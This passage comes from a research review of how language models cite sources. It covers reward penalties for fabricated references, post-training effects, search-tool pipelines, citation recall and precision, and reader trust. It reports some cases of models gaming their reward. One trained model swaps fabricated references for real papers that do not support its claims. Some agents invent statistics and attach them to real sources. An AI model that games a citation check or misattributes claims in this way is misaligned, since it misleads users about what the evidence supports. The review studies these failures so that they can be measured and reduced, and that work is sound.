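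An answer with no references scored −1. Goyal trained the model on up to 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on four answers to each of 40 other medical questions. At the best point in training, the share of references that the program couldn't match had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of verified references in the 160 answers had risen from 168 to 287.

The model gave 7.2 references per answer before training and 7.7 after, even though it would have scored higher by giving none. An answer with no references scores −1. Ignoring the small term for uncited sentences, an answer in which a share p of the references is real scores 3p − 2, which is higher than −1 only if more than a third of them are real. The share of real references was 14.5% before training and 23.3% at its best, and the average reward rose from −1.56 to −1.31.

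The reward favoured leaving out references, but the model kept giving them, probably because of the training method. For each question, the software generates four answers and strengthens those that score better than the others. If all four contain references, there is no answer without them to strengthen. A penalty can therefore favour vague answers without making the model vaguer, because the model never generates a vague answer during training. Training for longer didn't help, and the average reward had fallen to −1.41 by the end.

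There is no clear sign that the penalty made the prose vaguer. Goyal counted words and phrases such as "may", "suggests" and "further research", which overlap with vague attribution. Their rate fell from 4.18 to 4.05 per thousand characters in the main model and rose from 4.26 to 4.73 in a smaller one. But the reward also penalized sentences without a citation, so the model had less reason to write "studies show" than the hypothesis assumes.

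The references did become less complete. Before training, 54% included a DOI, and afterwards 14% did. Goyal suggests that inventing a DOI was risky because it could lead to a different paper. This is a small example of what the hypothesis predicts, since the model dropped a detail it often got wrong. More of the cited papers existed after training, but most references lacked a DOI to help readers find them.

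The model also began citing better-known papers. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This shift helped on many questions, but on one about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited well-known research on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward checked only whether a paper existed, so the model could score better by replacing a fabricated reference with a real paper that didn't support its claim.

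Goyal argues that the improvement was genuine partly because, before training, the answers with positive scores cited far fewer references than average, while afterwards they cited about the average number. That comparison is very weak, because only about three answers had positive scores before training and four afterwards. Stronger evidence is that the model improved on 30 of the 40 questions and that the share of answers in the lowest-scoring group, where every reference failed, fell from 39% to 28%.

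Still, this result comes from one small model and one test set. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama had a lower share of unmatched references (68.5%) without this training, so using a larger model helped more than the penalty did.

### Base models and the assistants made from them

The most direct evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. Naboulsi gave four versions of three open models the same 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had an obscure one, and a third had no correct source.

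The first version of each model was the base model. Developers had trained the second on example answers and the third on judgements about which of two answers was better. The fourth was the finished assistant. The table shows how many answers contained at least one citation, combining four different prompts:

| Version | Tülu-3 8B | Tülu-3 70B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
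| After example answers | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| After preference training | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| Finished assistant | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

The share of answers with citations rose during preference training, when it should have fallen if that stage had taught these models to avoid naming sources. The largest increase came earlier, when the models were trained to imitate example answers. That suggests they learned much of the habit of citing sources as part of how an assistant's answer should look, before preference training rewarded some answers over others.

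Post-training also increased the share of answers with a fabricated reference, from 9.0% to 40.7% for Tülu-3 70B, mostly because models cited more often. Among Tülu-3 70B's answers that cited anything, about 48% contained a fabricated reference both before and after post-training. For OLMo-2, the figures were about 62% before and 63% after. Only Tülu-3 8B clearly got worse by this measure, from about 44% to 65%.

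An instruction can also strongly affect citations. When Naboulsi's prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the share of post-trained models' answers with a fabricated reference rose from 39.5% to 68.9%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to 47.1%, so length can't explain most of the increase.

Unlike the assistants, three of the base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations. They may simply not have followed the instruction. Qwen2.5-72B, which its developer also calls a base model, behaved like the assistants, and its share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

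Another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all 12 versions, the share of answers with citations fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. On questions with an obscure source, the share with a fabricated reference fell from 29.4% to 8.2%. Vague attribution may have increased among the answers without citations, but the study doesn't separate answers that used phrases like "studies show" from refusals and claims with no attribution.

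If models had learned to account for the chance of being wrong, they should also have named fewer sources when a correct one was unlikely. With no extra instruction, 55.0% of answers to questions without a correct source contained a fabricated reference, versus 16.2% for questions with a well-known source. When a question has no correct source, naming one always loses c points if the grader checks, so it scores better than the vague phrase only if the vague phrase would lose even more.

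Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only features such as the number of citations and their format. It scored the finished OLMo-2 assistant's answer above its base model's in 86% of pairs. That fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the advantage came almost entirely from having more citations. No developer used this scoring model, but it shows what a grader who counts references without checking them would encourage. Naboulsi concludes that either such rewards or ordinary instruction-following could explain the fabricated references.

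The fabrication rates are rough because a language model with web search judged many of the references. When a person checked a sample, only 78% of those the model had called fabricated were. The increase in citing doesn't depend on those judgements, but it was measured on questions designed to ask for citations. The study therefore can't show whether post-training makes a model more or less likely to name a source when someone just asks how to study.

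#### Newer models and declining

Newer models don't seem to be giving up references either. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, compared four pairs of older and newer open models without internet access. The newer models cited far more and gave more fabricated references per answer in every pair. The share of references that were fake changed less consistently:

| Older and newer model | Fake share, older | Fake share, newer |
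|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V4-Pro | 10.2% | 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 and K2.6 | 5.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.5 35B | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B | 22.2% | 14.7% |

The researchers suggest that the newer models learned to cite while using a search tool and still cite when they don't have one. They call this a conjecture and haven't tested it. If it is right, this part of post-training makes models name more sources from memory, including sources that don't exist.

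Few models seem to have learned to decline to give references. When Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models for them, 24 declined less than 3% of the time. But a model that gives a reference when asked may still write "studies show" when it isn't asked for one.

#### The comparison that is missing

A better test would be to ask base models and the assistants trained from them ordinary questions that don't mention sources, then compare how often each names a real source, names a fabricated one, credits an unnamed authority or gives no attribution. If post-training teaches models to avoid naming sources, the assistants should use vague phrases where the base models name sources, especially for claims with obscure sources. If the base models use vague phrases just as often, the habit would come from the original training data.

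Researchers usually get a base model to answer questions by first showing it a few example questions and answers. These examples would encourage the model to cite sources if they include references and discourage it if they don't, so researchers could test each base model with both kinds and report the results separately.

To find out whether a penalty causes vagueness, researchers would also have to vary the penalty. They could train several copies of one model, changing only the penalty for a false reference. Naboulsi compared finished models and changed no rewards, while Goyal tried a single penalty and gave answers without references a negative score. Testing the hypothesis would require a version in which those answers lose no points. Some of the training examples would also have to contain "studies show" in place of a reference, so that training could reinforce the phrase if it scores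 better.

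## Does a search tool close the gap?

A search tool lets a model copy the details of a source instead of recalling them, so the model gives far fewer references to works that don't exist. But the tool closes only part of the citation gap. Some assistants don't search even when they can, and some search and then cite nothing. The pages they do cite are usually real and on the right subject, but often don't contain what the answer attributes to them.

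Suppose a student asks an assistant with a search tool whether spaced practice helps with exams. Producing a cited answer takes five steps:

1. The model decides whether to search.
2. It writes a query, such as "spaced practice exam results".
3. Search software returns a list of pages, and the software or the model selects passages to add to the model's input.
4. The model writes the answer.
5. The model, or a separate program, attaches citations to particular sentences.

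### When the model doesn't search

A search tool can't help when the model answers from memory without searching. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in 13,929 answers from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers came from 11 models with search turned on, in March and April 2025.

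| Models | Answers | No search recorded | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5,272 | 24% | 25% |
| Google's Gemini | 2,394 | 34% | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 6,263 | 2% | 11% |
| All | 13,929 | 15.6% | 30% |

The researchers counted a link as a citation only if the page appeared in the model's search log, so any answer with no recorded search counted as uncited. Such answers make up 52% of the uncited ones (2,179 of 4,170). The other 48% came after a search.

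Almost every uncited GPT-4o answer had no recorded search (1,242 of 1,309), so getting the model to search more often might have fixed most of them. That wouldn't have been enough for Gemini, because in 1,381 of its 2,198 uncited answers it had already searched and had pages it could have cited.

However, OpenAI's logs seem to list only some of the pages a model read, and 7% of GPT-4o's links led to pages that weren't in its log. The researchers discarded those links, so a few answers that gave a source may have been counted as uncited. The answers also came through the developers' APIs, the interfaces that other software uses, and an assistant's own website may display sources differently.

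Some questions don't need a source, so it matters little that 40% of answers about games and creative writing had no citation. But 43.6% of answers about education had none either, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that the choice of model mattered more than the topic.

Their main measure, the "attribution gap", counts relevant pages that a model read but didn't cite, which is different from the citation gap. Sonar typically read ten pages and cited five. If all ten pages said that spacing helps, five citations would be more than enough for the reader.

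Strauss and colleagues didn't count phrases such as "studies show", so the number of uncited answers that credited an unnamed authority is unknown. But when a model doesn't search, its input contains no source to name, and vague attribution is as likely as in any other answer from memory.

More recent models nearly always search when someone asks for a reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models with search turned on, asking each for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 99.9% of them, Gemini 3 Flash for 97.6% and GPT-5 for 94.7%. Of the 49 papers GPT-5 didn't search for, 48 were famous. These rates are weak evidence of how often models search when asked ordinary questions, because a request for a particular paper's details is a much clearer reason to search than a question about how to study.

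### Finding the right page

A search can fail because the query fits several works or because the search engine doesn't find the right one. Both happened when Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 informal descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references.

With ordinary web search, the model failed to find 30.1% of the papers and returned the wrong paper for 18.6%. When it could search DBLP, a database of computer science publications, the share it failed to find fell below 2%, but it still returned the wrong paper for about 15%. Searching the database couldn't resolve descriptions that fitted several papers. An assistant could ask the user which paper they meant, but the test didn't allow questions.

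Once the search returns pages, the system has to condense them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source deep-research agents, systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. In each system, some model-driven parts search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report.

The systems made few mistakes when they handled one page at a time. Only 0.9% of the sampled sentences had an error when MS-Agent summarized a single page, compared with 62.0% when Nvidia's AI-Q summarized all the pages from a query together. These errors include missing citations as well as unsupported statements. The two systems use different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference. But when AI-Q copied passages from single pages, only 3.8% of the passages lost context that a reader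 would need.

### Writing the answer and attaching citations

A model can find a relevant page and still misreport it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer in which GPT-4, using web search, recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The page it cited mentioned only biphasic defibrillators, which use less current and send it in both directions. The link worked and the page was about defibrillators, so a reader would have noticed the error only by reading closely or already knowing the difference between the two types.

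Systems also differ in whether they search for sources before or after writing the answer. Schreieder and colleagues found that in 58% of approaches that use outside sources, the software searches first and the model writes from the results. In another 18%, the model writes the answer and the system then looks for a source for each claim.

Suppose a model has learned that longer gaps between study sessions are always better. If it searches first, it may read in the Cepeda review that this isn't so, and correct itself. If it writes the claim first and then looks for support, it may find a study-skills page with the same mistake. The citation would pass a check because the page does support the claim, but the claim would still be wrong.

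For a reader who only wants to check a true claim, a source added afterwards can be just as useful as one found first, but it isn't evidence of where the model learned the claim. Searching first doesn't guarantee that the model used what it found, either. It can still answer from memory and cite whichever page looks closest, and the answer will look the same as one based on the pages.

In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the last two steps without the search. They gave 20 models questions about 711 PDF documents, along with the documents, and required each model to mark the part of the page that supported its answer. They had removed questions that one large model could answer without the documents, so the models should have needed the text.

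| Model | Answer score | Score when the marked passage must also be right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

All four models answered about equally well, but they differed greatly in how often they could show where the answer was. Testing answers alone would have made Qwen3.6-Plus look almost as trustworthy as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the difference may come from requiring the models to give the coordinates of a box on the page, since a model could correctly identify the paragraph it had used and still put the box in the wrong place. The first score gives partial credit, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the share of correct answers with wrong evidence.

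### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two measures that most later studies use:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an assistant's answer about spaced practice contains ten statements and eight citations. Six statements each have one citation that fully supports them. Two others each have a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the statement, and the last two have no citation.

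recall = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

precision = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

Deleting the two bad citations would raise precision to 1 but leave recall at 0.6, because citations would still support only six of the answer's statements. Attaching every page from the search to every sentence could raise recall but would sharply lower precision. Readers can rely on an answer's citations only if it does well on both measures.

Both measures differ from the citation gap. If all ten statements rest on published work, the gap includes only the two without a citation, because the answer names a source that a reader could find for the other eight. Recall, however, counts four failures. A search tool can therefore close the citation gap completely and still leave many statements unsupported.

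A citation that supports only part of a statement sometimes counts towards precision. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each half. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count. Liu and colleagues also treat every statement about the world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". An answer that leaves common knowledge uncited therefore scores lower on recall, although few readers would mind.

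#### The early results

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to four search assistants: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human judges found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

In one answer, an assistant credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet and cited NASA. The cited page said that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet, a much smaller claim. Someone asking about the telescope's discoveries probably wouldn't know enough to suspect the error.

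Answers people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some systems copied sentences from the pages they cited. A copied sentence usually matches its source but may not answer the question. The study covered only four assistants, so the size of the correlation is weak evidence about assistants in general, but it does show that perceived helpfulness can be a poor guide to citation accuracy.

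The first results from SourceCheckup, a program for checking medical citations, supported the same conclusion a year later. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers asked five models 1,200 medical questions and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. They used GPT-4 as the judge, and its judgments matched the consensus of physicians more often than individual physicians agreed with one another.

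Four of the five models invented a significant share of their web addresses. GPT-4 with web search did not, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it gave, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. The test was lenient, because a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one attached to a different sentence.

The kind of question mattered too. GPT-4's sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. It did better on questions based on Mayo Clinic pages and a reference work for physicians. A forum question may not have a clear answer on any one page, so the model has to combine sources or go beyond them.

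### Deep-research agents in 2026

The strongest models now reliably provide working links, but the linked pages don't always support the models' claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. For each cited claim, software checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

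| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on all three measures, and GPT-5.4 supported fewer of its claims than GPT-5.2. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, came second.

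The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage. A model that wrote three sentences of background and cited a source for the fourth could therefore fail three times for claims it never attributed to that source. The study describes 130 research questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

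Other tests give higher figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks found that the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, based on requests from Perplexity's users, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The test method seems to affect these results at least as much as the model does, so a single percentage means little without the rule for deciding which sentences a citation covers.

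#### Does more searching help?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times a model could use its tools. With a limit of two uses, the cited page supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4's share fell to 45.9% with a limit of 10. With a limit of 150, the shares were 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and 57.9% for Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant at every limit.

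The researchers think that the models become overloaded and mix up facts from different pages. This is plausible and fits AI-Q's trouble with summarizing many pages at once. But a model that can search only twice may also write a shorter report with simpler claims, which are easier to support. If longer searches led to longer passages between citations, the rule about earlier sentences would also lower the scores. To show that overload is the cause, researchers would have to keep the claims the same and change only the number of pages.

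#### Where the citations go missing

Hirsch and colleagues measured recall for three deep-research agents on 20 research tasks. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. They then traced each failure to the part of the system that caused it.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Across all of AI-Q's errors, about 31% were statements with no support in the material that part of the system had received. The rest were citation errors of three kinds:

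- The sentence matched the notes but had no citation.
- The sentence had some of the citations it needed but not all of them.
- The sentence relied on a note that had no citation itself.

In all three cases, the system kept the claim but lost the source. This is another way an answer can end up with a sentence like "research shows that spacing helps," even after a search. The researchers didn't count such phrases, so how often this happens is unknown.

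The other two systems failed differently. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal number of a set of notes instead of a web page, which readers can't use. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator tended to invent a precise statistic and cite a real source that didn't contain it. Unsupported statements made up 95% of its errors.

Simple changes helped AI-Q somewhat. Hirsch and colleagues instructed its orchestrator not to use information without a citation, then tested it on 50 tasks. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, without lowering report quality. Giving the orchestrator passages copied from the pages, instead of another model's notes, raised recall by about the same amount and raised precision to 94.1%. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the true gains in recall could be much smaller or larger than five points.

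A language model did the judging here too. Its labels matched people's final labels on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. That agreement is high enough to show that the orchestrator is the main problem in AI-Q, but too low to make small differences between error types reliable.

### Copying a reference exactly

Search should help most with the details of a reference, because the model only has to copy them. The BibTeX study tested this by asking three models for references in BibTeX, a standard format for storing them. The requests were easy because each prompt gave the paper's title and at least its first author. The models had to supply the rest, such as the year, journal, pages and DOI.

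The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details, got 3.5% partly right, took 1.0% from a different work or version, and invented 1.8%. They invented page numbers most often, at 4.5%.

The 50.9% figure is strict. The prompt included the title, but the models got it fully right only 80.6% of the time, mostly because of minor formatting differences that wouldn't stop a reader from finding the paper. But for authors, the main results are based only on the first author's surname. Requiring every author's surname would have lowered accuracy on authors from 90.7% to 79.6%.

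The models did much better on well-known papers:

| Papers | Details correct | Page numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| Published in 2025 or 2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% |

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* takes this as evidence that models lean on memory even when they search, arguing that fame wouldn't matter if they simply copied what they found. But recent papers are also harder to find, because search engines and databases take time to index them. Memory can't explain why GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, since all of them came out after its training data ended. Both causes probably contribute. Gemini 3 Flash still got 83.4% of the details right for recent papers, which shows that better searching can make up for much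 of the difference.

Retrieving more sources didn't make the models more accurate. GPT-5 typically retrieved 50 sources for each reference and Gemini only 8, but Gemini got more of the details right (88.9% against 81.4%).

Even with a source in its input, a model can replace an unfamiliar name with a familiar one. In Szeider's test with ordinary web search, Claude changed an author's name from "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". It also invented page numbers when it couldn't find them. Of its references, 6.7% contained a wrong detail of this kind, and only 28.2% were perfect.

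Szeider then had the model search DBLP and choose a paper, while ordinary software fetched the reference and wrote it straight to a file. The share of perfect references rose to 82.7%, and none had corrupted details. When the model had the same database but wrote out the references itself, only 47.1% were perfect, mostly because it left things out. Szeider also took the correct answers from DBLP, so a direct copy was bound to match whenever the model chose the right paper. Still, the comparison shows that many of the errors occur after the search has succeeded.

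The BibTeX study found a similar benefit when models drafted a reference and then corrected it against a record fetched by software. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Neither method checks whether the cited paper supports the claim, so a fully correct reference can still point to a paper that doesn't support it.

### Real sources that don't say it

Wikipedia is a large example of this outside the laboratory. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organization, which trains new Wikipedia editors, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the launch of ChatGPT, and staff spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand.

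Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, fewer than the staff expected. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources for information those sources didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

Wiki Education doesn't know which chatbot produced each article or whether the chatbot had searched the web. Some participants may have pasted in a chatbot's text and then found sources themselves, which could also result in citations to real sources that don't support the text. So the finding doesn't show that search tools caused the pattern, though one would expect the same pattern from models that find relevant pages but make claims those pages don't support.

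In the SourceCheckup results, GPT-4 with web search did better than the four models without it, both at providing working links and at supporting its claims. Search removes most of the invented sources and some of the unsupported statements. Among answers that cite anything, the most common remaining fault is citing a source that doesn't support the claim.

That fault takes more work to catch. Checking that every reference exists would have exposed the invented sources in about 12 of the 178 Wikipedia articles, but would have missed at least 107 others that failed verification. Someone had to read the cited sources in those articles to find that the information wasn't there.

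## How do readers treat unnamed sources, and what could a model say instead?

People trust an assistant's answers slightly more when they include citations, but they seldom look at the citations. It is less clear whether "studies show" also raises trust, because the most relevant experiments tested the effects of links and warnings, not the phrase itself.

### Citations, trust and checking

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cut every answer to at most three sentences and randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some people saw citations to pages that a Google search returned for the answer, while others saw citations to pages picked at random from the results for earlier participants' questions.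 Each citation was a number that showed its web address when the person hovered over it.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. The gains were small, and trust was already high without a citation. The analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

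According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the results support this only weakly. In the regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and having random ones lowered it by 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13 over no citations. That gain isn't much larger than the standard errors of the two estimates (about 0.09 each), and the paper reports no test of it. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference).

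*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides stronger support for the idea. In this preregistered, randomized experiment on a representative US sample, links and citations, even wrong or hallucinated ones, significantly increased trust in AI search results.

Ding and colleagues also found that people checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and that 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. These figures overstate how often people verified answers, because moving the mouse over a citation number counted as checking. Readers may be able to tell from a web address that a source is about something else, but not whether the page supports the answer.

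People gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Doubt may have led them to check, or seeing the web address may have lowered their trust, and the experiment can't separate the two. Checking a random citation didn't make them trust the next answers less.

### Does admitting doubt make people check?

An assistant might get more people to check its answers by saying that it is unsure. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in November 2025. Six people answered obscure trivia questions with help from a ChatGPT-based assistant that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers included the words "I'm not sure", and every answer had a source that either supported it or was clearly unrelated.

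People clicked "View Source" for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of those that didn't. The difference is large, but it comes from six people, and the paper reports no significance test.

The acceptance results are harder to interpret. After viewing the source, people accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one, so they seem to have acted on what they saw. But across all trials, including those where nobody opened the source, they accepted 60% and 55%. If these are simple averages over trials, people who didn't open the source must have accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source and only about 62% of those with a matching one. They had little reason to treat the two so differently without seeing the source. The researchers may have averaged the figures in some other way, but the paper doesn't explain how.

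### What users say next

In real conversations, users question an answer slightly more often when it appeals to authority. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label each user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it (for instance, by offering a correction). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

The ratio of checking to accepting was 18% higher for answers with attribution language than for other answers, after adjusting for topic, length, model and several other factors. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 7% higher. If users normally check 10 answers for every 70 they accept, an 18% increase means they check about 12 for every 70.

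This result is only weak evidence against the idea that phrases like "research suggests" simply make users question claims less, because nobody assigned the phrases at random. A model may appeal to research mostly on subjects that people would question anyway. The measure also includes named authorities, and it misses users who doubted a claim without saying so or looked it up elsewhere.

Users questioned answers with links even more. In a version of the analysis with simpler controls, answers containing a web address had a checking ratio of 1.73 and a challenging ratio of 1.86. Users may get links mainly when they have already started asking for evidence, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which citations raised trust.

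Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five answers that users accepted, checked or challenged, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of those answers.

None of these studies compares "Studies show that spaced practice improves retention" with "Spaced practice improves retention". *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes closer, with wordings that range from no note to "One source suggests the answer might be X" and "According to the verified source, it is X". But it tests language models, not people. Testing the same wordings on people wouldn't isolate the effect of an unnamed source, because the wordings also differ in how much doubt they express.

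Researchers could test the effect of "studies show" directly with a simple experiment. They would randomly include or omit the phrase in the same answer, then ask readers how strongly they believe the claim, whether they would act on it and how much research they think supports it.

### What "studies show" leaves out

Even when the studies exist, "studies show" leaves out who took part, how many there were and how large the effect was. For example, "Studies show that spaced practice improves retention" omits that Cepeda and colleagues looked only at verbal material, and how large a gain they measured. A reader could take it to mean that spacing doubles what a pianist remembers.

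Models often lose such limits even when they are summarizing a paper that states them. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broader claim, which the spaced-practice result can illustrate:

- a generic, which makes a claim about a whole category without saying how many members it covers ("spaced practice helps students")
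- a change from past to present tense ("people recalled more" becomes "people recall more")
- a recommendation ("students should space their revision")

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these. The table shows how many of the summaries did when the model was asked only for a summary, and when it was also told to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
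|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models generalize more, so a user who does this may get a broader claim instead of a more careful one.

People overgeneralize less than models, at least when they are experts writing for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 full articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries, while the experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles.

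Peters and Chin-Yee use a strict standard, under which a change of tense is enough to count as a broader claim. They didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, and they acknowledge that some generalizations are necessary. "Spacing improves recall of verbal material" is a fair generalization because much research supports it. The same wording would be unjustified after one small experiment, but "studies show" can introduce it in either case.

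The models in this test worked from the original text. A model answering from memory would probably lose at least as much detail, though the study didn't test that.

Readers may not notice that a source is unnamed. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generic statements as less credible than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as more credible. An assistant that checks its own draft for credibility may therefore miss vague attributions.

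Losing the hedges can also make a text more convincing. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after AI systems had passed them along a chain of 101 steps. The chain made hedged language more assertive, and readers rated the later versions roughly 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a 7-point scale. But the rewriting changed more than the hedges, and what people intended to do did not change as much.

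### Credit and context

A citation also gives credit and shows where a claim fits in earlier research. Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that careless citing does neither, for example when a writer cites a famous article and overlooks the original source. They say this most harms researchers whose work already gets too little credit, including women. They argue that a language model can't be accountable for such choices, so researchers who use its text remain responsible for every claim and attribution.

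Their piece is a short letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about scholarly writing, not an experiment. A student asking how to revise for an exam has less need to know who deserves credit, but the context would still help, because a claim with one supporter and many critics deserves less confidence than one most researchers accept.

"Studies show" credits nobody and leaves out the context. Naming the likeliest source only partly fixes this, because models recall famous papers best and their fabricated references tend to credit prominent scholars. A model that always named its likeliest source could shift credit towards researchers who are already widely credited.

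### Four ways to answer without a search tool

Suppose a model has no search tool and has to choose how to present a claim. It could name the likeliest reference with a warning, say "studies show", state the claim plainly or describe what kind of support the claim has. The best choice depends on the claim, so it helps to compare three:

- Spaced practice improves recall of verbal material, which many experiments support.
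- Spaced practice helps with mathematics, which is contested if one goes by the mixed results in Moss's 1996 review.
- Saying "I'm not sure" more than doubles how often people check a source. For this example, assume that the claim rests only on the pilot by Sohn and colleagues.

| Policy | Verbal recall | Mathematics | "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest reference | "I think this is in a 2006 review by Cepeda, but check it." | "I think Moss reviewed this in 1996, but check it." | "I think Kim tested this in 2024, but check it." |
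| "Studies show" | "Studies show that spacing improves recall." | "Studies show that spacing helps with mathematics." | "Studies show that admitting doubt doubles checking." |
| Plain claim | "Spacing improves recall." | "Spacing helps with mathematics." | "Admitting doubt doubles checking." |
| Basis | "This is the usual textbook view; I cannot name a study with confidence." | "I recall mixed results, but I can't name a review with confidence." | "I recall one small experiment, but I can't identify it." |

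#### Naming the likeliest reference

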